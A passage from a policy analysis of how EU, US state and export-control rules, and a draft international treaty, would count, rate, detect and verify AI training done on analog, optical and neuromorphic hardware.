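The final state laws have a revenue test but no cost test. They define a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in annual revenue. This test adds duties for developers that have already trained a frontier model, but the laws do not cover a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however high its developer's revenue.

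President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Harned notes that the order had a separate reporting rule for data centres with fast networks and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Read literally, that rule would have raised the same problem for analog machines before they had trained any model.

### Generated data and reinforcement learning

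Developers could use analog chips to generate training data long before they could use them to update weights. The EU and state laws explicitly address different parts of this work.

| Work | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts (recital and Commission guidance) | Counts (statute) |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded text (Commission guidance) | Unclear, as the definitions don't name it |
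| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count (Commission guidance) | Unclear |
| Generating answers in reinforcement learning | Probably counts (inference) | Probably counts (inference) |
| Training a reward model, or a parent model for distillation | Need not count (Commission guidance) | Unclear |

In the Commission's example for private synthetic data, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find those ten. The same logic should apply to the answers a model generates in reinforcement learning, but the Commission's guidance doesn't mention them, so their inclusion follows only from its general rule.

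Under the state laws, the total must include "computing for the original training run" and for later reinforcement learning. Generating and scoring answers is part of reinforcement learning, so the computing for it probably counts. Computing used to generate synthetic data is less certain to count, because a developer usually generates the data before the training run that uses it.

Analog inference could affect whether a model crosses the EU threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model on GPUs with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, using private text from another model of the same size. Analog chips generate three tokens for every token the developer keeps. At 2 operations per parameter per token, generation also takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations:

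6 × 10²⁴ + 6 × 10²⁴ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

An equivalent count puts the model above the threshold, while a literal count leaves it at 6 × 10²⁴. Noise widens the gap. Based on Feng and colleagues' flash-memory test, a developer who wanted only correct answers would have to generate about 46% more answers, and the Commission's rule also counts the rejected ones. If the text were publicly accessible, however, the developer could exclude the compute used to generate it, whatever the hardware.

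### Who has to prove the count

A developer in the EU must estimate training compute before starting the main training run. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, and must give the figure to two significant digits and describe the method. In the example, the developer would report an equivalent count as 1.0 × 10²⁶.

The developer can then argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but must provide the evidence. It could cite noise as part of its argument. Under the fit from Kumar and colleagues, 10²⁶ operations at 4-bit precision are equivalent to only about 1.9 × 10²⁵ at full precision. Benchmark results would be more persuasive, because that fit comes from small models on digital chips. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, and the developer's duties continue until the Commission decides.

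A developer who relied on the literal count would not notify the Commission. The Commission could then designate the model and fine the developer for failing to notify. To do so, it would presumably have to show that the run exceeded 10²⁵ floating-point operations, since the presumption depends on that fact. With access to the training records, both sides might agree on what the machine did and disagree only about the meaning of "floating-point operation".

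In New York, the attorney general would have to bring a civil case against a large frontier developer, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Plaintiffs normally have to prove their case, so the attorney general would probably have to show that the model's training exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The definition has no exception for weak models, so a noisy model just above the threshold would count as a frontier model even if it did poorly on benchmarks.

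*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Without one, a court might hesitate to penalise a developer that had disclosed its method and applied it consistently.

### Duties that would still apply

Even on the literal count, the EU would treat the example as a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's guideline is 10²³ operations for models that generate language, images or video, and the literal count of 3 × 10²⁴ is 30 times that. The developer would have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An open-source release could remove the documentation duty but not the other two. How the analog work is counted would affect only the additional duties for models with systemic risk, such as evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from cyberattacks.

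Those duties can also apply to a model that doesn't meet the compute threshold. Under Article 51(1), high-impact capabilities are enough, and the 10²⁵ figure only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The developer must comply once the Commission informs it of the designation, and can ask for a reassessment after six months.

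Annex XIII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists the criteria for designation, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Officials can also estimate computation from a combination of other variables, including the cost, time and energy of training.

Energy use would be a misleading guide to the size of an analog run. The example run would take about 44 GWh on Rubin chips at 16 bits. Hardware ten times as efficient would use 4.4 GWh, and officials who assumed the run used ordinary GPUs would estimate it at about 10²⁵ operations. Benchmark results don't have this problem, since they measure the finished model.

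The states have no comparable route. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed SB 53 by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the attorney general's power to adjust the definition. If a court accepted the literal count, the developer would not have to publish a safety framework or a transparency report for the model. California and Illinois would encourage but could not require it to report critical safety incidents.

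A large company would probably have other models above the threshold, but its duties for those would not extend to the analog one. An independent auditor might still notice the omission. From January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire one every year to check their compliance. An auditor reviewing a company's safety framework would need to know which models it should cover, and could ask how the company had counted the analog run. A company with no other frontier model would not have to hire an auditor.

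## How export controls define an AI chip

US export controls apply to the chip itself, so an analog chip needs a rating before anyone has trained a model on it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list of controlled goods, and entry 3A090 covers AI chips. BIS (2023) gave the entry its present structure, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full amended text. A later rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, changed who needs a licence but not the technical parameters, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

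### The rating formula

The entry covers integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units" that reach certain levels of total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of MACs per second, in trillions, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the TOPS figure on a datasheet. The bit length is that of the largest input to the multiplication. Manufacturers have to use the speed for dense matrices and add up the TPP of all processing units on the chip. If a chip supports several number formats, the one with the highest TPP counts.

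An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Rubin reaches 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at both 8 and 4 bits, so its TPP is 140,000.

The entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
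| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Neither paragraph applies to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker doesn't design or market it for data centres.

### Rating the EN100

EnCharge rates its EN100 laptop accelerator at 200 TOPS but doesn't state the number format, which makes a twofold difference.

- At 8 bits: 200 × 8 = 1,600
- At 4 bits: 200 × 4 = 800

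Both ratings are well below 4,800. The 8-bit rating of 1,600 is exactly where the density limits begin, so it would matter if EnCharge sold the chip for data centres. If the chip used a modern manufacturing process, a die of up to about 270 square millimetres would fall under 3A090.a, and one between 270 and 500 under 3A090.b. At the 4-bit rating, the chip would fall under neither paragraph, whatever its die size. As a laptop chip, it is exempt at both ratings.

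The formula for total processing performance (TPP) uses the bit length of the inputs, regardless of how accurate the result is. IBM's 64-core chip takes 8-bit inputs, so its 63.1 TOPS give it a TPP of about 505, even though its weights are only precise to 3 or 4 bits. A noisy analog chip can therefore get the same rating as a more accurate digital chip.

Arrays that split their numbers are harder to rate. Suppose an array performs 100 trillion 8-bit MACs per second, but sends each input one bit at a time and stores each weight in two 4-bit cells. Its TPP is 2 × 100 × 8 = 1,600. But each full MAC consists of 16 smaller ones, which multiply a 1-bit input by a 4-bit weight. The array performs 1,600 trillion of these per second, and counting them gives a TPP of 2 × 1,600 × 4 = 12,800. The lower figure makes more sense if customers can only use the full 8-bit operation, but officials could argue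 for the higher one because the rule is that the highest TPP counts.

The formula gives no useful answer for some hardware. The light in Microsoft's optical loop has no bit length between one round trip and the next. A network of oscillators doesn't perform multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), so its TPP would be zero or undefined no matter how well it worked.

### Chips made in older processes

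Performance density counts only the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors, in which the part that carries the current rises from the silicon like a fin instead of lying flat. Most manufacturers switched to these transistors at around the 16 or 14 nm generation. A chip made entirely in an older, planar process has no applicable area to divide by, so its performance density is undefined. The most sensible reading is that only the 4,800 limit applies to it.

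This was probably a safe simplification for digital chips, because old processes can't fit much performance into a die. Analog arrays depend less on small transistors, and several of the chips described earlier use 28 nm processes, which are planar. 3A090 would not cover a planar data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,700, but it would cover a non-planar chip with the same TPP unless the die exceeded 2,900 square millimetres, which is far larger than any ordinary chip.

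Combining the two processes can instead raise a chip's performance density. Feng and colleagues' chips bond a 28 nm flash die to a 12 nm logic die. Suppose a larger version had a TPP of 1,600, with 400 square millimetres of flash and 100 of logic. Dividing the TPP by the whole area would give a density of 3.2, but the rule counts only the logic die, which gives 16, almost three times the limit for 3A090.a. Moving the digital circuits onto a planar die would leave the chip with no performance density under the rule, even though its analog computation would not change.

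### How the measure changed

Export controls have rated computers by speed for decades. In 1991, regulators adopted Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, with each operation weighted by the bit length of its numbers. The weight for b-bit numbers was 1/3 + b/96, which gives 1 for a 64-bit operation and about 0.42 for an 8-bit one.

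Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops, replaced CTP in 2006. It was simpler to calculate and focused on scientific supercomputers by counting only floating-point operations of at least 64 bits, so low-precision AI arithmetic added nothing to a computer's score.

| Measure | 64-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTP | 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| APP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
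| TPP | 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The table shows how much one operation counts under each measure, relative to a 64-bit floating-point operation. CTP would have given 8-bit analog hardware a high score and APP would have given it none.

Fixed limits also become outdated as processors improve. BIS (2023) expected single processors to reach 2 weighted teraflops within a year and 2.5 by 2025, so companies would soon be able to exceed the existing APP levels "without any additional technology".

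The first AI chip rule, in October 2022, multiplied TOPS by bit length and set the limit at 4,800. This finally counted low-precision arithmetic, but the rule applied only to chips that also had fast links to other chips. BIS (2025) recounts that the agency then learned that some chips the rule didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did. The 2023 revision dropped the link-speed requirement and added performance density. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that density was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. Companies had also complained that TOPS could be calculated in several ways, so BIS defined TPP in terms of MACs.

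One of the four paragraphs in the 2022 version covered "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" computational units and multiplied their TOPS by a fixed factor of 8, so the EN100 would have scored 1,600 regardless of its number format. In 2023 the agency removed all four paragraphs, and the new text mentions only digital processing units.

### Does an analog chip have a "digital processing unit"?

Almost every analog chip contains some digital circuits, such as the ones that correct the readings on IBM's 64-core chip. 3A090 doesn't define "digital processing unit", so it is unclear whether such circuits are enough to bring the whole chip under the entry.

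As with training compute, regulators could use a literal count of the digital circuits' operations alone or an equivalent count that includes the analog arrays. Suppose a future analog data-centre chip performs 2,000 TOPS with 8-bit inputs, and its digital circuits do one 8-bit MAC for every 256 in the arrays.

- Equivalent count: 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, about the same as an H100
- Literal count: 16,000 ÷ 256 ≈ 63

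The chip would be far above the limit or far below it, depending on three words.

The best argument for the equivalent count is that the formula adds up TPP over "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without the word "digital". On this reading, a chip needs at least one digital unit to fall under the entry, and then every unit on it counts. A note to the entry also lists neural processors and in-memory processors among the chips it covers, but this gives limited support because both kinds can be fully digital.

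The equivalent count seems the better reading, because BIS presented the 2023 text as a simplification that expanded the scope of the control, which makes a deliberate exemption for analog chips unlikely. A manufacturer could still argue that the digital units themselves must reach the limit, which is a natural way to read "digital processing units having" a certain TPP. It could also argue that BIS must have meant something by deleting a paragraph about analog units. That deletion makes the equivalent count less secure here than it is under the EU's AI Act.

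Sellers unsure how a product is classified can ask the agency to classify it or give an advisory opinion. The agency's general guidance of June 2026 was about which companies the controls cover, not how products are classified. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026), the guidance confirmed that the controls apply to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, even when they operate elsewhere.

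An optical chip with no digital circuits of its own would be outside 3A090 on either count. A company could put the converters and control logic on a second chip and ship the two separately. Whether that would avoid export controls depends on the rest of the control list.

### Entries for neural, optical and analog computers

Entry 4A004 covers neural computers, optical computers and systolic array computers, along with components specially designed for them. It defines them by type and sets no minimum speed, so even a slow optical computer is covered.

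Entry 4A004 comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agree on a common list of sensitive goods. BIS revised 50 entries, including 4A004, when it implemented the group's 2017 changes. Other members are expected to control the same machines under their own laws, whereas 3A090 began as an American measure.

The controls define neural and optical computers narrowly. A neural computer is, roughly, a device whose hardware can change the strength and number of its connections based on earlier data. An array that trains itself with the Tiki-Taka algorithm could qualify. An array that only runs a finished model is less likely to, because the operator writes the weights in advance. An optical computer must represent data with light and build its logic from directly coupled optical devices. Lightmatter's processor might not qualify because it adds up the products electronically.

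A machine that qualifies is subject to national-security controls, which generally require a licence for exports to China. *Classification Details*, an online summary of the entry, lists two licence exceptions: LVS for low-value shipments and GBS for shipments to a group of less sensitive countries.

The 2023 rule added a stricter category, 4A004.z, for neural and optical computers that also meet the performance parameters of 3A090 or 4A090. Exporting these computers requires a licence for much the same destinations as exporting AI chips, and the low-value exception doesn't apply. But an official has to work out a machine's TPP before putting it in this category, so the problems with bit length and digital units apply here too.

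Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain controlled AI chips, meaning chips that meet 3A090.a, and a note to the entry includes analog computers. An analog computer with an H100 inside is covered because of the H100, while one built from analog chips alone is covered only if those chips have a high enough TPP. The note therefore doesn't extend the controls to any analog chip that 3A090 leaves out.

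### What the rating decides

Under the November 2026 rule, sellers of 3A090 chips need a licence to ship them to China and many other destinations, including Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil, with exceptions for some American buyers. BIS normally refuses licences for China, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they are already on sale in the United States and meet other conditions.

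The bandwidth limit would hardly restrict analog chips that hold the whole model in their arrays. Even the EN100, which relies on external memory, reads it at only 68 gigabytes per second. An independent American laboratory must also confirm the TPP before a shipment leaves the country. For an analog chip, the laboratory could measure how many passes the arrays make per second, but it would still need official guidance on which bit length to use and which circuits to include.

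TPP also sets the limit for remote access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for chips going to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and other embargoed countries. That is about 760 H100s or 86 Rubin GPUs. For the hypothetical analog chip, the limit would be 750 chips on an equivalent count. On a literal count, the chip isn't a 3A090 item, so the data centre could install any number without a licence under this rule, unless another entry such as 4A004 applied.

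One part of 3A090 relies much less on counting operations. BIS found that designers could misrepresent a chip's performance and that the factories making the chips often couldn't check. Since 2025, a factory that makes advanced logic chips in a 16/14 nm or newer process, or with non-planar transistors, has had to presume the chips fall under 3A090.a. It can overcome this presumption if the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and a trusted company packages it. The factory may estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die area by the transistor density of the process. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, for example, 30 billion transistors correspond to 300 square millimetres of silicon, whether the circuits on it are analog or digital.

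The presumption would therefore catch a large analog chip made in a modern process, but not one made in a planar 28 nm process. The November rule tightened the presumption further, and factories now need a licence to ship such chips to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorised by the agency, according to Greenberg Traurig. An approved designer can still overcome the presumption with a datasheet that lists the chip's TPP and performance density as below the limits. If the designer of the hypothetical chip used the literal count, the datasheet would list a TPP of 63.

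## Finding and verifying non-digital compute

Training laws and export ratings rely mostly on what developers and manufacturers report. To check those reports or find unreported projects, authorities need physical evidence. They can watch chip factories, measure a site's electricity use, rerun parts of a training run or put counters inside the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Its taxonomy leaves out neuromorphic, quantum and optical devices, so any estimate of how well the mechanisms would work on them is largely inference.

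### Factories and supply chains

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI. They think inspectors could monitor chip production because the supply chain is concentrated. Most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably runs in only two or three plants and relies on ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor. Inspectors could also recognise today's AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their matrix-multiplication circuits.

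Analog chips depend much less on these suppliers. Factories were making chips at 12 and 14 nm before EUV machines went into production.

| Hardware | Manufacturing process | Needs EUV | Needs HBM for its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI GPUs | Mostly 5 nm | Yes | Yes |
| IBM's phase-change chips | 14 nm, with an added material | No | No |
| Flash chips in Feng and colleagues' test | 28 nm flash bonded to 12 nm logic | No | No |
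| Resistive array that ran AGAD | 130 nm | No | No |

The light-carrying parts of an optical chip gain little from a finer manufacturing process, because a silicon channel must be several hundred nanometres wide to guide light at telecoms wavelengths. The surrounding electronics do benefit. Lightmatter's six-chip processor contains 50 billion transistors, which would take up an impractical area if made with an old process.

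A country without EUV machines or HBM could therefore make some of these chips, but a large training run would need much more than the arrays. In the earlier example of a run with about 10²⁶ operations, digital circuits did 3% of the work, which would occupy about 900 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation. If digital processors also calculated the weight updates, they would do a third of the work, which would require nearly 10,000 H100s over the same period. Training also needs a lot of fast memory, even when the weights never move, because it has to store each layer's intermediate results for the backward pass. The arrays also need links to each other, and a design that bonds flash to logic needs advanced packaging.

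Factory capacity is a weaker limit. At the density of IBM's 64-core chip, one copy of a model with a trillion weights would need about 34 square metres of silicon, or nearly 500 standard 300 mm wafers before losses. The 29,000 H100s needed for a 10²⁶ run take up about 24 square metres. A process with features twice as large would need four times the area, but a big factory handles tens of thousands of wafers a month. Production lines that can reliably add phase-change or resistive material are probably scarcer.

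Inspectors would also have more factories to watch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants making chips below 14 nm in 2023. Older processes are much more widespread. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on compliance hardware for AI chips, propose an international registry of chips, data centres, factories and manufacturing equipment, with random inspections. If analog training became practical, the registry would have to include older production lines that mostly make chips for cars and appliances.

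### What is known about China

American controls on chipmaking give China a reason to look for hardware that doesn't need the most advanced processes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted more equipment for making advanced chips. It also added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because advanced AI models need its capacity and speed. The HBM controls would do little to stop an inference chip that stores the whole model in its arrays.

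According to the rule, Chinese leaders have sought an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry for decades, and the state has directed companies to put significant resources into building one. This is an American account of Chinese aims, written to justify the controls. It concerns chips in general and is not evidence that the state plans to replace GPUs with analog hardware.

The two analog chips from Peking University described earlier have striking reported results, but they are research chips for calculations other than those used in language models. Neither shows that a Chinese company can mass-produce analog hardware for language models. Sales figures and independent tests of a product would be much better evidence.

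Domestic digital chips look like a nearer alternative to imported GPUs than analog hardware does. Scher and colleagues write that China's emerging domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. Experts disagree about how far behind it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one assessment that China is generations behind in key areas, such as EUV lithography, and another that its newest chips approach parity with recent Western designs. It also cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's innovation. That could benefit analog research, but a government short of advanced chips may gain more from improving its digital ones.

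### Electricity and heat

Large data centres are hard to hide partly because they draw so much power. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate how easily authorities could find sites of different sizes. Assuming 1.4 kW per H100, including its share of the site's other power use, their size categories convert to power draw as follows.

| Capacity in H100s | How easily authorities could find the site | Power with H100s | Power with hardware ten times as efficient |
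|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 140 MW | 14 MW |
| 10,000 | Probably | 14 MW | 1.4 MW |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 1.4 MW | 0.14 MW |
| Below 100 | With difficulty | Below 0.14 MW | Below 0.014 MW |

A tenfold gain in efficiency moves each site down one row. A site with the capacity of 10,000 H100s would draw as much power as 1,000 H100s do today, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether a site drawing that little could be detected. The power needed for the earlier 10²⁶ run would fall from 41 MW to 4 MW. Sites would also be harder to detect with infrared cameras, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat.

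The table assumes that the whole site becomes ten times as efficient, but by Amdahl's law a device that replaced only the matrix multiplication would probably save much less. Digital chips are also making sites less visible, as the earlier figures for Rubin showed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that efficient chips make data centres easier to conceal, and their treaty would restrict research into such chips. If analog arrays needed more silicon, buildings might shrink less than power use, so satellite images could still reveal a large site.

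Electricity use is an imprecise signal even for GPUs. BLOOM, a large language model, used about 3,600 kWh a day during training, or an average of 150 kW. To estimate the number of operations from such a figure, an observer has to assume how efficient the chips are. Climate simulation and other scientific computing can also produce a power profile similar to that of AI training, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often someone monitoring power would mistake one for the other.

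A cloud company can look more closely at the workloads it hosts. According to the same taxonomy, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power, network traffic and processor use. Another signal is the share of instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations (MACs). An analog array can perform 262,144 MACs after a single command, so software trained on GPU data would need retraining for analog machines.

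Memory writes could be a different clue to whether an analog chip is being used for training or inference, because training writes to the memory cells constantly while inference hardly writes to them at all. Some chips may also lack the circuits for backward reads and rapid updates. Aarne and Petrie propose photographing a random sample of finished chips in great detail to check that they match the approved design, and the same inspection could show whether an array has those circuits. Their absence would not rule out training, since a chip that only does forward passes can still take part in physics-aware training.

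### Rerunning parts of a training run

An inspector who knows where the chips are still has to find out what they did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to do this for GPUs and similar data-centre chips:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the training data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
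3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, match their snapshots to the transcripts and check that the training described would have produced those weights.

The framework builds on earlier research into "proof of learning" and requires authorities to track chips from the factory so that a developer cannot leave some out. Shavit points out that untracked chips limit how small a training run inspectors could reliably detect.

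*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes how to check a training transcript. The verifier selects suspicious segments and some random ones, then retrains each from its starting weights. If the resulting weights differ from those the developer reported by more than a set distance, ε, that is significant evidence that the transcript is false. If 5% of the segments were false and the verifier reran 60 at random, the chance of including at least one false segment would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

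*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes re-executing segments of a run in a data centre that both sides trust. This could verify practically every property of the run, including the model's architecture and data, because the developer hands over the full transcript. The paper estimates that logging weights on the chips would take one to five years to develop. The checking methods also need more work, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has proved the existing protocols secure.

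The check works only if an honest rerun gives nearly the same weights. GPUs can produce slightly different results because they round after each addition and may add numbers in a different order. If each sum is rounded to three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Careful programming can keep the order the same, so a verifier can use a small ε.

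An analog array cannot remove its noise by fixing the order. Suppose every update adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ to each weight. After n updates, two honest runs typically differ by

σ · √(2n)

per weight. For a segment of 100 updates, this gives:

- Digital chip with σ = 0.000001: about 0.000014
- Analog array with σ = 0.001: about 0.014

If training moved a typical weight by 0.02 during that segment, the digital tolerance would be less than a thousandth of the real change, and the analog tolerance would be about 70% of it. The values of σ are illustrative. Small differences can also grow, because later updates depend on earlier weights, and the formula leaves this out.

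Averaging over many weights would help, because independent errors across a billion weights produce a very predictable total distance. A verifier who knew σ could notice even a small departure from it. But real errors are not fully independent. Cells drift at different rates, and uneven responses to pulses pull weights towards each cell's symmetry point. The developer would probably also supply the noise figures, so the verifier would have to measure the device's noise independently.

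Restoring the starting weights is difficult too. If a cell's range is 1, writing its weight to 4-bit precision adds a typical error of 0.018, nearly as large as the 0.02 change the verifier wants to check. Rerunning the segment in a trusted data centre would add error from the differences between the two physical devices, and simulating it digitally would require measurements of the original device.

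Mixed schemes are easier to verify because a digital processor keeps a precise copy of the weights. The verifier can use that copy to recalculate what each array should have produced. If the correct sum is 17 and the array read 16.8, the verifier judges only that one reading, and errors do not accumulate over a segment. This requires a record of the readings, but saving them all would be impossible. In the example run, 512-row arrays would produce about 6 × 10²² readings. At one byte each, a billionth of them would fill about 64 terabytes, which is manageable if the verifier can choose the sample without the developer's influence.

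### Mortal computation

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, used the term "mortal computation" for computation whose learned weights work only on the device they were trained on. Ordinary software is "immortal" because any suitable computer can run a copy. Hinton suggested giving up this ability to copy in order to save energy, and training each device to work with its own imperfect components.

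The tiny layer from earlier shows why copying fails. It should multiply inputs of 3, 5 and 2 by weights of 2, 1 and 3 and add the results to get 17. Suppose the first two cells let through 20% less current than their settings imply. Training compensates by raising those settings to 2.5 and 1.25, so the total is still 17. On a device with accurate cells, the same settings give 7.5 + 6.25 + 6 = 19.75. In a large network, such errors occur across many layers, so a copied model could fail completely.

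This would solve one problem that Shavit leaves open. Once someone has trained a dangerous model on GPUs, copies can spread undetectably and run on consumer hardware. Thieves could not usefully copy a mortal model as a file. They could try to train a second model to imitate its outputs, a method called distillation, but they would need access to the device and enough compute for another training run.

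Inspection would become harder. A regulator could not take a working copy to its own laboratory, and a saved checkpoint would mean little without the device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a chip could record snapshots of its weights by storing a hash, a short digital fingerprint. Two noisy readings of the same analog weights would produce different hashes, because changing even one bit changes the hash completely. The chip would have to save full readings instead, or hash a digital copy if it had one.

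Kashif and colleagues raise a related objection, arguing that neuromorphic chips that keep learning in use are hard to audit by testing outputs, inspecting weights or reviewing training records. Tiny differences in the weights can change how the whole network behaves, so an auditor may not be able to reproduce a result. They suggest studying the network's dynamics instead, such as which states it settles into and how its pulses synchronise.

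The conclusion that audit and certification "become obsolete" is too broad. An operator may be able to turn learning off before a test, and an auditor can read the weights on a digital chip such as Loihi exactly. Mortality, where a model works only on the hardware it was trained on, is also partly a design choice. The main tests of language models on analog arrays started from digital weights, and a company that sells the same model to many customers has a strong reason to keep it portable.

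### What a meter on the chip would count

A built-in meter could avoid some of these problems by recording work as it happens. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that no functional prototype exists, even for GPUs. The paper compares three designs, each of which would carry over to analog chips differently.

| Design | How it works on a digital chip | Difficulty on an analog chip |
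|---|---|---|
| Many small security blocks | Each block controls some essential logic and reduces an allowance as the chip computes | Blocks can control the converters but not the currents |
| One protected processor | It monitors the instructions and data going in and out | Much of the work causes no outside traffic |
| Existing performance counters | They already record FLOP and memory use on H100s | They would have to count array passes instead |

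For a crossbar, the most natural event to count is a converter reading. In an array with 512 rows, one reading represents 1,024 digital-equivalent operations. The conversion from readings to operations also has to account for how the array represents numbers. An array that splits its inputs and weights may need 16 readings for one full sum, so counting each as 1,024 operations would overstate the work 16-fold.

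The small security blocks could take up a larger share of an analog chip than of an H100. Each block has up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of the transistors on an H100. In an older process that fits 10 million transistors per square millimetre, that many would cover 40 square millimetres, over a quarter of a chip the size of IBM's 64-core one. A designer could use fewer blocks, but the chip would be somewhat less secure.

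A protected processor outside the chip would miss more. Microsoft's optical loop can make thousands of round trips between taking in an input and returning an answer, and an outside meter would record only the input and the answer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits based on FLOP, with memory operations and the speed of links between chips as secondary checks. But the memory check could also miss work, because an array that never moves its weights performs few memory operations for each calculation.

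For oscillators or thermodynamic circuits, a meter could record how many times the device ran and for how long. Converting those records into an operation count would still require an agreed reference method.

### Which hardware a treaty would cover

A treaty needs definitions before anyone can install meters or register chips. The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²². It defines FLOP by "the number of mathematical operations done", using the higher of the equivalent number of 16-bit floating-point operations and the total in the format used. Because it refers to equivalent operations, the draft can cover an analog array more easily than the EU's AI Act can, but it does not say how to convert noisy or continuous calculations. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters by gradients or another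 learning method, which should include learning in a physical device.

The draft's chip definitions fit non-digital hardware less well. It defines "advanced computer chips" as those made with a 28 nm or finer process, and describes AI chips as a subset of these. IBM's 14 nm chips could therefore count as AI chips, but the 130 nm array that ran AGAD could not, however well a larger version worked.

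Scher and colleagues reduce this problem in their notes by looking at a cluster's total speed instead of the label on each chip. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared, monitored facility if its chips could train or run AI. But they measure speed by TPP, so the problem of how to rate analog chips remains. Sixteen of the hypothetical analog chips would just exceed the limit if each were rated at a TPP of 16,000, but a cluster of about 4,000 could go unmonitored if officials counted only the digital circuits on each chip.

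The draft also sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total on 16 H100s. If analog cells count as memory, a trillion 4-bit weights take up 500 gigabytes, well below the limit. Training with Tiki-Taka's separate gradient and reference arrays would triple that to 1,500 gigabytes and bring the cluster under monitoring. The memory limit is therefore a useful second test, but only if the treaty's definition of memory includes conductances.

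Aarne and Petrie think imperfect definitions can still work. After the US revised its chip rules in 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal ways around the controls, which they take as a sign that the definition covered the right chips. That is good evidence for GPUs, but nobody has tested the definition on analog chips in any quantity. They also expect governments to renegotiate technical limits as technology changes. For registration, they suggest a low threshold, since listing a chip costs little and makes later oversight easier.

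Scher and colleagues accept that a new approach needing fewer AI chips would probably require changes to their treaty and could make enforcement much harder. They would try to prevent this by restricting research on more efficient AI chips and by allowing restrictions on brain-inspired AI if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The 28 nm definition creates a gap in the chip research restriction too, because a more efficient analog chip made with an older process would not literally be an "AI chip".

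## Other measures regulators could use

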